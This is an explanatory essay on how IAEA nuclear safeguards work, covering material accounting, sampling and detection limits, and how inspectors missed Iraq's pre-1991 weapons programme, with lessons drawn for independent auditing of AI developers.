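# How nuclear safeguards changed after missed violations, and what AI auditing can learn from them

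## What nuclear inspectors and AI auditors are asked to verify

Nuclear safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. AI auditing is a much newer practice, in which independent experts check the safety and security claims of companies that train advanced AI models. In both fields, the work usually begins with a list that the inspected party drew up. An inspector can confirm every item on the list and still miss what that party left off. This happened in Iraq, whose hidden weapons programme came to light only in 1991, after years of regular inspections.

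A *declaration* is what the inspected state or company says it has and does. A state's first declaration is normally its initial report, an official statement of all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the state's safeguards agreement takes effect (IAEA glossary, 2022).

*Correctness* means that everything in the declaration is accurate. If a state reports forty drums of uranium powder in a store, and inspectors count forty, weigh them and confirm that they hold the declared material, the entry is correct. *Completeness* means that the declaration includes everything it should. If the state also has an unreported forty-first drum in a shed across the road, the declaration is incomplete, even though the entry for the forty drums is correct.

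A *miss* is a breach, a danger or a false statement that a check should have caught and did not. For example, inspectors might sign off the forty drums while a forty-first goes to a weapons programme. In AI, a miss can happen without anyone breaking a law or rule. Testers might report that a chatbot refuses to help with malicious software, for instance, but users get that help from it a week after release.

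Completeness is much harder to check than correctness. An inspector checking correctness goes to a known place with a number to compare, but one checking completeness has to look for something that may not exist, without knowing where it would be. If the search finds nothing, it may just have been a poor search. After Iraq, the Director General acknowledged in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) that it is harder to provide assurance that a state has no undeclared activities than to verify the material it has declared. The agency does not offer certainty about either property. Its glossary rules out absolute assurance and sets "credible" assurance as the aim.

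When an inspection misses a violation, someone has to find out why, because different causes need different remedies. The inspectors may have measured badly, lacked the right to enter a neighboring building, or had that right but no reason to use it. Better measuring equipment would help only with the first of these. Nuclear inspectors have been working through this problem since 1991. People who design or judge AI audits need to know how to find the cause of a missed violation, and which of the nuclear remedies would still work on an AI company.

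### The promise that states make

The IAEA grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. It opened in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency's early safeguards covered particular items that one country had supplied to another. The first case, in 1959, was a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. A state could lawfully keep everything else it owned outside the system.

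The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, changed that for most of the world. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article II bars every other party from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from seeking help in making them. Article III requires those parties to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA safeguards only specified items there.

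The treaty leaves the procedures to a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA, the *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. Nearly 50 governments helped draft the model text over 82 meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the IAEA published it in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Its first two paragraphs contain the core commitments. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control anywhere, and the IAEA has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. Day to day, the state keeps accounts of its material and reports them, and inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements.

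The text later sets a more technical objective, the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Carlson and colleagues think the
 phrase "for purposes unknown" is especially important, because it means the agency does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work, may report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion took place. A similar rule would help AI auditors. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) describes limits to the nuclear rule, however. The Board can choose whether to report, and the agency can judge only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, not whether it has honoured the NPT as a whole.

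States also kept some protections. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, must guard commercial secrets, and must obtain the state's consent to the inspectors it sends. Non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors, remain lawful, and a state may remove material from safeguards for them under an arrangement with the agency. No state had done so by 2020, according to Carlson and colleagues. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) mentions continuing consultations with states that plan naval reactors.

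The IAEA and Brazil disagreed about how much the word "all" covers. In 1995 the IAEA held that the agreements had always covered the material a state should declare as well as the material it did declare, and that the agency had done little to check completeness before Iraq for practical reasons, not legal ones. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) reproduces Brazil's objection from the Board's records. Brazil said that the Board had affirmed the completeness requirement only for the initial inventories of two particular countries, and that a safeguards agreement was a legal instrument that could not evolve by itself. If the agency wanted further commitments, Brazil argued, it needed another legal instrument.

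The 1972 wording favours the IAEA, since it is hard to ensure safeguards on all material while looking only at the material on the list. But Brazil had a point about method, because when the agency later sought regular access beyond declared facilities, it negotiated a separate text, the Additional Protocol, which each state is free to accept or refuse. An AI auditor whose mandate is vague about unlisted items can expect the same argument, probably when it most needs access to them.

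The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, 182 of them under comprehensive agreements. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. These figures measure effort and show little about whether inspectors missed anything. According to the European Union, the agency's report for 2025 concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material, including any undeclared material, had remained in peaceful use. The agency was still evaluating another 63 states that had accepted both the comprehensive agreement and the Additional Protocol. An unfinished evaluation does not imply a violation, but it gives an idea of how much longer it takes to verify that a state has declared everything than to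 verify what it has declared.

### Two routes to a weapon

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without nuclear material, so safeguards follow the material. There are two main ways to get it.

The first uses uranium. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons typically use around 90%. Similar machines can produce both, so inspectors are interested even in enrichment plants with an entirely peaceful purpose.

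The other route uses plutonium, which is found in nature only in trace amounts. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the most common kind of uranium, absorbs neutrons. Someone then has to separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called *reprocessing*.

The IAEA's threshold for each route is called a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. UNIDIR puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (20% or more).

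A state can cheat on either route without building a secret site. It can produce highly enriched uranium at a declared enrichment plant and not report it, or it can put unreported uranium targets in a declared reactor and remove them once plutonium has formed. According to the agency's glossary, inspectors in states with comprehensive agreements therefore look for unreported production at declared facilities, as well as diversion of declared material and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

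### Model evaluations and AI audits

In AI auditing, the *developer*, a company that trains advanced AI models, takes the place of the inspected state. A *model evaluation* tests what such a model can do or tends to do. Testers might have the model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets, or send it a thousand dangerous requests and count how many it refuses.

Developers run these tests themselves and publish many of the results in *system cards*, which are safety reports on particular models. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Private research groups such as METR and Apollo Research also evaluate models, and system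 cards often cite findings from outside the company.

An *AI audit* is an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices that draws on non-public information. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Outside testers can repeat the test to check the figure. An auditor would also want to know whether the tested model is the one customers now use, and whether the company ran other tests with worse results. The auditor might ask how well the company protects the model from theft, and who had the authority to delay the release. The answers are in training records, internal documents and the memories of staff, so testers who receive only the model cannot get them, however good their tests are.

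Full audits of this kind were still mostly a proposal when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They set out four grades of confidence, called AI Assurance Levels, and judged the top two not yet feasible. They found that most outside assessment relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers that gave assessors more access usually did so under private, one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and could influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors published. Several of the paper's authors are at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing more audits and also know at first hand how access works.

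The concepts of correctness and completeness apply fairly easily to AI. An auditor with the records can check whether a developer has correctly stated the computing power used in training. Completeness is again harder to verify. Every line of a system card may be accurate even though the developer has softened or withheld a bad result, or runs a more dangerous model only inside the company and has published nothing about it. No AI equivalent of INFCIRC/153 requires every developer in the world to list all its models and open the list to one inspectorate.

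In other respects, the AI auditor faces problems that the nuclear inspector does not. Unlike a state that knows it is hiding plutonium, a developer may not know what its own model can do, so even an honest and complete declaration can be badly wrong, and finding a concealed file would not correct it. Plutonium also changes little in a month, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the model or the software around it. Finally, AI has no agreed threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium, below which a discrepancy matters less.

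States with comprehensive agreements have less freedom to refuse inspectors than AI developers usually have to refuse auditors. Such a state may object to a particular inspector, but if its repeated refusals impede inspections, the case goes to the Board of Governors. A developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can usually decline to sign the contract.

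## Checking declared material, and what the accounts cannot show

An inspector can check a declaration of nuclear material much as an accountant checks a warehouse. The inspector compares the amount recorded in the books with the amount measured in the building, then has to decide whether ordinary error explains the difference. The 1972 model agreement treats this process, called *material accounting*, as the fundamental method of safeguards, with seals and cameras in support. The IAEA (2014) kept it at the core in a later document on planning safeguards for whole states.

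### Balancing the books

The accounts cover one *material balance area* at a time, a zone in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring or estimating all the material present. The calculation for the period between two inventories is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the stock at the start, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the measured stock at the end. The part in parentheses is the amount that should be there according to the books. If a fuel plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg. If staff measure 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

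Whether 3 kg matters depends on the form of the material. Most reactors hold their fuel in units that inspectors can count and identify, so the MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, the accounts almost never balance exactly, because every scale and laboratory analysis has some error and material sticks to the insides of pipes and filters. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained uranium. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its standard error, σ, which combines the errors of all the measurements used to calculate it.

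Inspectors also compare the plant's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements. They weigh containers, measure the radiation the material gives off, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. They can distinguish used fuel under water from a dummy by its faint blue glow.

A state that wants to steal nuclear material from its own plant can keep accurate records and hope that inspectors mistake the loss for measurement error. Or it can falsify the records, so that a container holds less than its label states, which inspectors can catch only by measuring the container. The IAEA's glossary lists other tricks, such as overstating how much material went to waste, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Inspectors can counter the borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time.

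Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. Some seals also log each opening electronically. Cameras record what happens while no inspector is there. A worker may break a seal by accident, so when inspectors find a broken one, they measure the contents to check for theft. Where remeasuring would be difficult, they normally use two devices instead of one. These methods only work for containers that inspectors know about.

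### How much, and how soon

The significant quantity sets how small a loss inspectors must be able to find. It allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a bomb. The *timeliness goal* sets how quickly they must be able to find the loss. It reflects how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has a secret plant ready to do so. The table combines the conversion times in the IAEA's glossary with the goals that Carlson and colleagues list.

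| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
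| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, the time allowed for detection is longer than the conversion time. Inspectors could meet the detection goal and still learn of a theft of plutonium metal about three weeks after the weapon parts were ready.

Some critics also think the significant quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the NRDC, an American environmental group, that a one-kiloton weapon needs 1 to 3 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill, and a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kg. If those estimates are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors plan to detect. But with a lower threshold,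 inspectors would have to check more containers.

### Checking a sample

Suppose, as an illustration, that a store holds 200 sealed containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. Checking them all would be slow and expensive. The IAEA's basic formula gives the number to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- n is the number of containers to check.
- N is the number in the store, here 200.
- d is the smallest number that must be empty for a significant quantity to be missing. At 1 kg each, 8 kg means eight containers.
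- β is the accepted chance of missing the loss, here 10%, or 0.1.

The eighth root of 0.1 is about 0.75. Subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.25, and a quarter of 200 is 50. The reasoning is simple enough to check by hand: if inspectors open a quarter of the containers at random, each empty one has about a three-in-four chance of escaping, and the chance that all eight escape is 0.75 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 10%. (The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for 50 containers gives 9.5%.)

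The sample shrinks quickly if inspectors accept a higher risk of missing every bad container. The IAEA commonly plans for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of picking at least one, which in this store would mean checking about 50, 17 or 6 containers. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, a 90% chance would require checking 88.

For a sample to reveal a theft, it must include a container with missing material, and the instrument must be able to detect the loss. If a thief took half a kilogram from each of sixteen containers, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99% of the time, but inspectors would need an instrument that can tell a half-full container from a full one. If the thief instead took 40 g from all 200 containers, every container in the sample would be short by only 4%, and a quick radiation check might not detect the loss in any of them. Inspectors therefore use quick tests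 on many of the sampled containers and slow, precise ones on a few.

### When the error is bigger than a bomb's worth

Sampling works well when the material sits in containers, but a large reprocessing plant is much harder to check. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in the material balance. That gives a standard error of about 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity.

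Even if nobody steals anything, the MUF will vary around zero by roughly that much. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 263 kg in total, which is nearly 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. With the 1% false-alarm rate that the IAEA's glossary gives as typical, the loss that inspectors could detect 95% of the time rises to about 318 kg.

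These figures illustrate a single yearly balance, but the difficulty they show is real. To detect an 8 kg loss with the same confidence, the plant would have to measure its yearly flow to within about 0.03%. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% for enrichment plants, the lowest for any type of plant.

Specialists have long known this. An assessment in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that inspectors could meet the detection goals for a sudden theft at plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. They would miss a slow theft at a plant of that size unless the designers added special features, and plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need further capability. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants, for political as well as technical reasons, according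 to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The IAEA did not dispute the basic problem, and Carlson and colleagues describe how it worked with member states on guidelines for plants so large that accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year.

One way to compensate is to balance the books more often. In a month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so a 1% error is under 7 kg and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. That helps against a sudden theft, but a thief who takes 700 g a month will pass each monthly test and have 8 kg by the end of the year. Inspectors can add up the monthly differences and look for a trend, but this does not remove a constant error, such as one from a scale that reads slightly high all year.

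They therefore rely on more than the accounts. Radiation detectors at the exits can register plutonium leaving by the wrong route, even if nobody can measure the plant's total stock to the nearest 8 kg. Other instruments run day and night without an inspector, and the IAEA may keep inspectors continuously on site at plants with large amounts of plutonium. The 263 kg limit therefore applies only to the bookkeeping, although it is difficult to express how much these other measures add as one probability.

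### Places that nobody checks

Better measurements cannot make up for places that inspectors never enter. Suppose a country has 100 buildings where it could hide nuclear work. Inspectors are allowed into 25 of them, and if one of those contains a violation, they find it 95% of the time. If the violation is equally likely to be in any of the 100 buildings, the chance of finding it is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%.

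A government that is hiding something knows which buildings the inspectors visit, so it will not choose a building at random. If it uses an inspected building only one time in ten, the chance of detection falls to 9.5%. If it avoids those buildings altogether, the chance is zero, however good the instruments are.

A perfect check of the same 25 buildings would raise the chance of finding a violation from 24% to only 25%. A cruder check that worked 80% of the time but covered half the buildings would raise it to 40%. Returning to the same 25 every month could never raise it above 25%, since the other 75 would remain uninspected. But if inspectors could choose 25 buildings at random on each of four visits, they would have about a 66% chance of finding a violation that stayed in the same building. Auditors can use the same calculation when dividing a budget between depth and breadth.

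Inspectors at the plutonium store know that N is 200, because the operator declared 200 containers and they can count them. But nobody can give them a reliable N for all the places in a country where someone might enrich uranium, including hidden buildings, so they cannot work out what share they have covered. Nor can they infer the detection rate for the whole country from a high rate at declared sites.

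### Why states accepted this in 1970–71

The governments that negotiated the model agreement knew that a state might build secret plants. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA assumed in its own analysis that a state making weapons would have some. It expected material to pass between the secret plants and the declared ones, so that inspectors checking the declared plants would find something missing or something that should not be there. The agency also recognised that a weapons programme might have no such links. It believed that its inspectors could not detect such a programme, and that other governments would pass on what their intelligence services found.

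There were also political reasons to focus on declared material. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the period that inspectors roaming through sovereign states in search of secret sites would be "universally unacceptable". Cost was another concern, and the Board asked the negotiating committee to study how to pay for safeguards. The IAEA explained in its *Bulletin* at the time that the technical task also became more complicated when safeguards expanded from single installations to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material.

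The solution was to follow the flow of material and measure it at a limited number of *strategic points*. These are agreed places, such as the entrance to a process line or the door of a store, which together should give inspectors all the information they need. The NPT had endorsed this approach. The IAEA's *Bulletin* account of the committee's consensus links the approach to cost-effectiveness, and says that safeguards should not hamper economic development and should interfere as little as possible with a country's nuclear activities.

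On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the strategic points and see only the specified records. They must make visits as few and as short as effective safeguards allow. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, although the agreement permits some unannounced visits. A site that holds no more than 5 kg of plutonium, and handles no more than that in a year, gets at most one routine inspection a year. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state may ask for a separate balance area around it, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the machinery.

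Under these rules a company could admit foreign inspectors without giving its technology to competitors, and governments could predict the burden. The rules also told a state in advance where inspectors would normally go. The agency could request a *special inspection* of other places if it found the state's information inadequate, but Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) write in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that people came to see this as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. They conclude that some of the limits were essential in 1970 to make the system affordable and technically sound, but that the compromises left gaps. That seems fair, since a committee that insisted on access to every building in every country would probably have reached no agreement.

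The system did much of what its designers wanted. Rosenthal and colleagues report that there had been no significant diversion of declared material under an NPT safeguards agreement, and they credit strong accounting. The evidence is best for reactors and storage sites, where a missing fuel assembly is hard to explain. It is weaker for the largest processing plants, where the accounts could balance within their normal error even if a serious amount of material were missing. No one can count the diversions that governments never attempted because they expected inspectors to notice.

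The IAEA carefully limited its annual statement for 1986 to nuclear material "under Agency safeguards", which it concluded had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for. That conclusion could be true even if a state had an entire weapons programme outside safeguards. Inspectors made declared material risky to divert to weapons, which also gave a government that wanted a bomb a good reason to work where they did not look, as Iraq did.

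## Finding out why a violation was missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. Leslie Thorne, a former IAEA safeguards official who led one of the teams that searched Iraq in 1991, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas made up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest of Tuwaitha, but the inspectors had no firm information about it and no routine right to enter it.

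After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA rechecked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found almost all of it. It reported the results to the UN Security Council in the *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997). Iraq had bought 4,514 kg of natural uranium from Italy for the fuel laboratory, and inspectors found all but 191 kg of it. The laboratory's books for 1982 to 1990 already listed more than that amount as waste or unaccounted-for material. Inspectors also located all the highly enriched uranium in the reactor fuel, nearly 50 kg. Measuring the declared material more accurately would not have exposed the weapons programme, because Iraq had mostly kept the programme out of the accounts.

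### What Iraq hid

Iraq did much of its secret research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had never visited, some of which were next to buildings they had visited. Rosenthal and colleagues write that this research included converting uranium into several chemical forms, testing enrichment machines, and working on a neutron initiator, the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction.

Part of one violation took place inside a safeguarded building. Iraq put unreported uranium into the IRT-5000, a declared reactor, and later separated the plutonium in a laboratory elsewhere on the site. It did this three times and obtained about 5 g, far less than the 8 kg that inspectors plan to detect. Wider access might have led inspectors to the laboratory, but they already had access to the reactor. They inspected it only twice a year, so Iraq had months between visits to put the uranium in and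 take it out.

The production plants were at other sites. A fertiliser works at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border, extracted uranium from phosphate ore. Iraq purified this uranium at Al Jesira, near Mosul, and turned some of it into uranium tetrachloride, the feed for an enrichment plant at Tarmiya. It was building a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing centrifuges at Al Rashdiya, building a factory at Al Furat to make them, and preparing to develop and produce the weapon itself at Al Atheer.

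The Tarmiya plant used *electromagnetic isotope separation* (EMIS). A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had enriched uranium this way in the Manhattan Project and then switched to another process, so some people called EMIS obsolete. Thorne disagreed because computers and particle accelerator technology had improved so much since the 1940s that the method could work well for a government that did not mind the cost.

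When bombing stopped the work in January 1991, only eight separators were running at Tarmiya, and only intermittently. The plans called for 90, according to an inspection report to the UN Security Council. Iraq had aimed to have its first weapon in 1991, but the IAEA found no sign that it had produced more than a few grams of weapons-grade material.

### How the programme came to light

Iraq's defeat in the war gave inspectors powers that they did not have under any safeguards agreement. On 3 April 1991, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related equipment within 15 days, accept urgent inspections, and let the IAEA remove or destroy whatever the resolution prohibited. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) describes the inspectors' access to people, documents and technology as unconditional.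 Baute directed the IAEA's Iraq office, which in 2003 correctly reported that it had found no evidence that the programme had restarted.

The IAEA had missed the programme, and it was also in charge of investigating it. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American national laboratory, the first chief inspector, Demetrius Perricos, recalls going to New York with the agency's legal director while US officials were drafting the resolution. They secured the nuclear work for the IAEA. An outside body might have been freer to criticise the earlier inspections. But the IAEA's safeguards staff already knew how to measure nuclear material and work as a team, and Thorne reports that the new UN teams for missiles and chemical weapons took longer to get started. Governments also lent the IAEA specialists in enrichment and weapons, expertise that most of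 its own staff lacked.

In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Nine days later it listed the material already under safeguards, as well as the Al Qaim plant and 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. It left out Al Jesira, both EMIS plants and all the centrifuge and weapons sites.

The first team, of 35 people, left for Baghdad on 14 May. Bombs had disabled every important building at Tuwaitha. Some inspectors went looking for the declared reactor fuel, part of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The staff readily showed them where it was. Other inspectors searched the rest of the site and found stripped buildings, burnt records, and rubble that someone had apparently brought in to cover the traces of earlier work. These findings were suspicious but didn't show what Iraq had been doing there.

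The team had also heard that Iraq might be enriching uranium at Tarmiya, and had instructions to look for centrifuges. It found no proof of enrichment, but it noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which made little sense for what Iraq said was a transformer factory.

Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons. New intelligence about an EMIS programme arrived at about the same time. Experts who had worked on the American calutrons in the 1940s studied the first team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the inspectors now knew what to look for.

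The second mission began on 22 June. One government later told the UN Security Council that it had briefed the inspectors about enrichment equipment at the Abu Ghraib army barracks. According to the UN, Iraq turned the inspectors away from the barracks on 23 and 25 June and let them in on the 26th, after the equipment had gone. On 28 June they arrived without warning at another military camp, near Falluja. Guards held them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove ahead of it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it only partly covered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to extracts from agency reports in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

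These weeks offer some evidence that inspectors need good information and prompt access as well as legal powers. In May they had sweeping legal powers but were looking for the wrong technology. At Abu Ghraib they knew what they wanted and where it was, but Iraq moved it during a three-day delay. They succeeded at Falluja because they had good information and gave no notice. The size of the magnets also helped, because Iraq could not easily hide them in a hurry, as it might have hidden a few documents.

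The Security Council sent a high-level mission to Baghdad that included the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix. Iraq promised immediate access but did not yet offer a full declaration. On 7 July, with pressure growing for tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to enrichment work by EMIS, centrifuges and a chemical method, and to separating plutonium. It still maintained that it had complied with the NPT. In August, the Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* rejected this claim and condemned Iraq for breaking its safeguards agreement.

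Iraq also kept denying that it had worked on a weapon. In September, an intelligence tip led the sixth team to two buildings in central Baghdad, where Iraq had carelessly left many documents. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and, as Iraq later admitted, removed those on weapon design. The inspectors kept some that proved the real purpose of Al Atheer. When they refused to give up the documents, Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days in front of television cameras. One progress report described work on an initiator for an implosion bomb, and payrolls and organisation charts showed how large the programme was. In October, Iraq acknowledged its weapons research.

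Even with the powers of Resolution 687, the IAEA took more than four years to learn that Iraq had started a crash programme in August 1990 to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraq revealed the programme after Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law, left the country in August 1995. Kamel had supervised the weapons programmes, and Iraq expected him to talk. IAEA inspectors had checked all the fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990 and found it in place. By January 1991, Iraq was able to start extracting the uranium. On the usual schedule, the inspectors would have returned about six months after their November visit, but the agency estimates that a state needs only one to three months to turn such material into weapon parts. The war intervened, and Iraq never diverted the fuel.

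### How much uranium Iraq had reported

Two good sources disagree about whether Iraq reported the uranium it bought from Niger and Portugal. Thorne writes that the July declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared the uranium from Niger and Portugal. The disagreement affects the explanation of why the violation was missed, because an unreported import breaks the safeguards agreement, while a reported one shows that the reporting rule worked.

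The IAEA's 1997 report gives the most detailed account. By then, inspectors had compared Iraq's letters to the agency with the shipping lists, and had weighed and sampled the material.

| Uranium | Amount | Did Iraq report it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, shipments of 1980 and 1982 | 286 tonnes of concentrate | Yes |
| Niger, first shipment, 1981 | 137 tonnes of concentrate | Yes |
| Niger, second shipment, 1982 | 139 tonnes of concentrate | No |
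| Brazil, 1981–82 | 24 tonnes of dioxide | No |
| Al Qaim, Iraq's own production | 168 tonnes of concentrate | No, and it did not have to |

Both earlier accounts were therefore partly wrong. Iraq had reported all the Portuguese uranium, contrary to Thorne, but only half of what it bought from Niger, contrary to Rosenthal and colleagues. The unreported amounts in the table add up to about 332 tonnes, somewhat less than Thorne's figure. He was writing soon after the discovery, and the IAEA did not confirm the Brazilian quantity with Brazil's government until July 1994. Iraq's figure for Al Qaim was also suspiciously low for a plant of that size. The agency checked it against daily production records and ore samples and found it broadly believable, because the plant had run badly.

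Rosenthal and colleagues were right that Iraq had not misused the concentrate from Niger and Portugal, which inspectors found in its original form. But Iraq might soon have started processing it. By December 1990, Al Jesira had used up the supply from Al Qaim, and its staff were preparing the plant for the imported concentrate.

The sellers' reporting duties may help explain which shipments Iraq reported. Portugal notified the IAEA of its sales, but Niger and Brazil were outside the NPT at the time and had no duty to do so. Iraq reported everything from Portugal, nothing from Brazil, and the first of two shipments from Niger. Iraq seems to have been more careful when the IAEA could check its report against the seller's, although this does not explain why it reported the first shipment from Niger.

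### Sorting the causes

Rosenthal and colleagues distinguish between faults in the text of the 1972 model agreement and faults in how the IAEA and its member states applied it. Governments have to negotiate a new text, but the agency can change some of its practices under its existing powers. Other causes were assumptions that were easy to overlook because nobody had written them down.

| Why inspectors missed the programme | Where the fault lay |
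|---|---|
| They could routinely enter only agreed points in declared facilities | Text |
| Some uranium was too impure for full safeguards, or exempt from them | Text |
| Iraq could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to report a new plant | Practice |
| Nobody had to report equipment | Text, based on an assumption |
| The IAEA left some of its powers unused | Practice |
| Governments did not share evidence about Iraqi purchases | Assumption |
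| People expected members of the NPT to keep their promises | Assumption |

Baute argues that if inspectors had been given wider access to Tuwaitha, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in the undeclared buildings there. That is probably true, but Iraq might have moved the laboratories, since it had already put its production plants elsewhere. Moving them would have taken time and money and might have attracted attention. Even so, wider access to Tuwaitha would not have given inspectors a reason to visit Tarmiya.

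The model agreement applies its full procedures only to uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. States must report imports and exports of less pure uranium, but not domestic production. Iraq therefore did not have to report the concentrate from Al Qaim, and the agency had no effective way to notice when Iraq sent it to Al Jesira for secret processing. In its research at Tuwaitha, Iraq also used small amounts of material that the agreement exempted from safeguards. The exclusions had the sensible purpose of concentrating effort on the material closest to a weapon, but they hid the start of Iraq's supply chain.

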